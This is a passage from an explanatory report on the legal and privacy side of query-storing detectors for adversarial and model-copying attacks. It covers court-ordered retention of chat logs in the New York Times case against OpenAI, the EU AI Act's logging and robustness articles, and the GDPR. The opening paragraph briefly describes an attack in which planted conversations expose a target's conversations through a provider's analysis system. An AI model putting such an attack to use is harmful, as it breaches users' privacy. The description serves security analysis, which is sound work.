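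The two tests are compatible, because the outside testers apparently didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations. Anthropic questioned how practical the attack would be but acknowledged the risk, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. The attack also requires the system to analyse the target's conversation. Even so, the result is good evidence that several informal protections can fail together. Annamalai and colleagues favour formal guarantees, which a similar system called Urania provides.

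### When a court wants the logs

A court can order a provider to keep data that its retention policy says it will delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models, and argued that users' conversations could contain evidence of copying. On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete.

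The order covered most consumer accounts and ordinary developer access. It didn't apply to customers with zero-retention contracts, because there was nothing to preserve. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November the magistrate judge ordered it to remove identifying details from a sample of 20 million conversations and give the sample to the news organisations. The district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The users in the sample weren't parties to the case, and removing names protects them less if they described their own circumstances.

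A detector's query store could be subject to the same demand. Fingerprints would reveal much less than conversations, at least to someone without the salts. A store cleared daily would contain little unless a court ordered the provider to stop clearing it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act deals directly with adversarial examples, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many medical devices and some uses of AI in hiring, policing and biometric identification. Article 15 requires them to resist attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 doesn't require a query store, so a provider could try to comply by using adversarial training or a purifier.

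Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The logs must help people trace risks and monitor the system, but this doesn't generally require keeping every input. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the input data for any search that produces a match.

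These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Separate rules have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 and require adequate cybersecurity. The Act's recitals mention model theft as one of the threats to consider.

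By contrast, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the personal data an organisation holds to what its purpose requires, and allows it to keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Hashing a picture doesn't necessarily exempt it from these rules, because a provider that holds the salts and the account records may still be able to connect a fingerprint to a person.

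Article 6 of the GDPR permits processing for a legitimate interest that people's own rights don't outweigh. Recital 49 recognises network and information security as such an interest, but only where the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". A provider that could detect attacks with fingerprints it deletes daily would find it hard to justify keeping the pictures for a year. Preventing competitors from copying a model less clearly counts as network and information security, because the copier uses the service's ordinary answers and may never threaten anyone's data. The provider could still claim a commercial interest, but would have to weigh it against its customers' privacy.

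Health data has extra protection under Article 9, and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to justify processing it. A company that offers a classifier for skin photographs and wants to compare each new one with those from other patients needs another legal ground, such as explicit consent or a law that protects the safety of medical devices. If it relies on consent, an attacker can refuse, and the detector then can't check the attacker's photographs.

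The six-month minimum is easier to reconcile with early deletion. The company could delete fingerprints every day and keep only an event log of when the detector refused a query and how close the match was. But months later, nobody could check whether a refusal had stopped an attack or turned away a patient who had sent the same photograph twice.
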